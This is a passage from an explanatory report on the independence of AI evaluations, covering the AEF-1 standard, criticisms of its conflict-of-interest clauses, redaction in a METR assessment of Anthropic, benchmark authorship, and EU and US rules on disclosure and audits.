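New questions also cost money. A 500-question test that replaced a fifth of its questions four times a year would need 400 new ones annually. At $300 to $1,000 each, the range in the job advertisements for FrontierMath, those would cost $120,000 to $400,000 before review. Wohnig and colleagues accept that the scheme wouldn't suit every purpose and present it as an addition to open benchmarks.

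### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its minimum conditions for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed to the standard. SecureBio, another member, also helped develop it. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own independence, much as some developers write the benchmarks for their own models.

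Bak-Coleman went through the main clauses on conflicts of interest in a post on 3 December 2026:

| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | Bak-Coleman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Control (§2.2) | The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The clause doesn't bar control by the developer's competitor |
| Ownership (§2.4(3)) | The evaluator must disclose a competitor's equity stake in it | Disclosure doesn't prevent the arrangement |
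| Employment (§2.4(5)) | The evaluator must state whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
| Other conflicts (§2.4) | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The rules are too lenient on ties through family, friends and colleagues |

AEF-1 doesn't seem to stop a developer from paying for an evaluation. SecureBio, which has adopted the standard, sometimes asks companies to cover its costs. It discloses whether it received funding and never accepts money that depends on the results.

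The objection about employment is probably the most convincing and the easiest to address. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report evaluating OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't include the researcher's recent job at OpenAI. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could use a similar period.

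METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is another example. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was "No". This was literally correct, and METR evidently told its readers about the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of METR's report. A stricter rule would also have limited the evaluator's role. For example, when American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

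The heart specialists also count ties to companies with competing products as conflicts of interest, while AEF-1 treats them more leniently. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

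Evaluators may go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back, which is harder to write a rule against. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't cut off access when it dislikes the findings. That protects the current review, but the developer can still choose not to invite the evaluator back. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. A lenient evaluator would then be more likely to stand out, though the developer could still choose all of the evaluators.

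The forum does not seem to have published a reply to Bak-Coleman by 5 December, two days after the post.

An evaluator can meet these conditions and still be unable to show its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to tell readers whether they depended on redacted material. Readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential information for redaction but gives them no right to hide poor performance.

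None of the AEF-1 clauses in the table covers who wrote the benchmark. An evaluator with no ties to OpenAI could run HealthBench with OpenAI's criteria and OpenAI's grader and still satisfy the clauses on control, ownership and employment. The general clause on conflicts might cover this, but it is about the evaluator's conflicts rather than the author's.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a framework for analysing joint tests between countries, treats independence as depending partly on who defines the tasks and metrics and how results are scored. It recommends that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. A developer could adapt this by letting outside experts or rivals write part of its benchmark, though their questions might vary in quality and rivals could favour their own models.

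### What the law requires

No AI law or official code in force appears to require a developer to disclose who wrote or funded a benchmark it reports. The closest rules are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must include external evaluations in their safety reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If their models could pose systemic risks, they must also give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

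These duties mainly cover testing for serious risks, so a developer could comply with them and still advertise a coding or health score without mentioning that it wrote the test.

American states have focused on auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws and bills. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, but only of catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require similar checks every six months. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent verification should also cover everyday risks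 and the products that businesses build on these models, which would bring verification closer to what most benchmarks measure.

General advertising law may go further. In one example in the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, a drug company that pays for outside research and then advertises the findings should disclose the payment. A developer that advertises its score on a benchmark it funded is in a similar position. But the guides are the agency's interpretation of the law on deceptive practices rather than binding rules, and it's unclear how they would apply to a score the developer measured itself.
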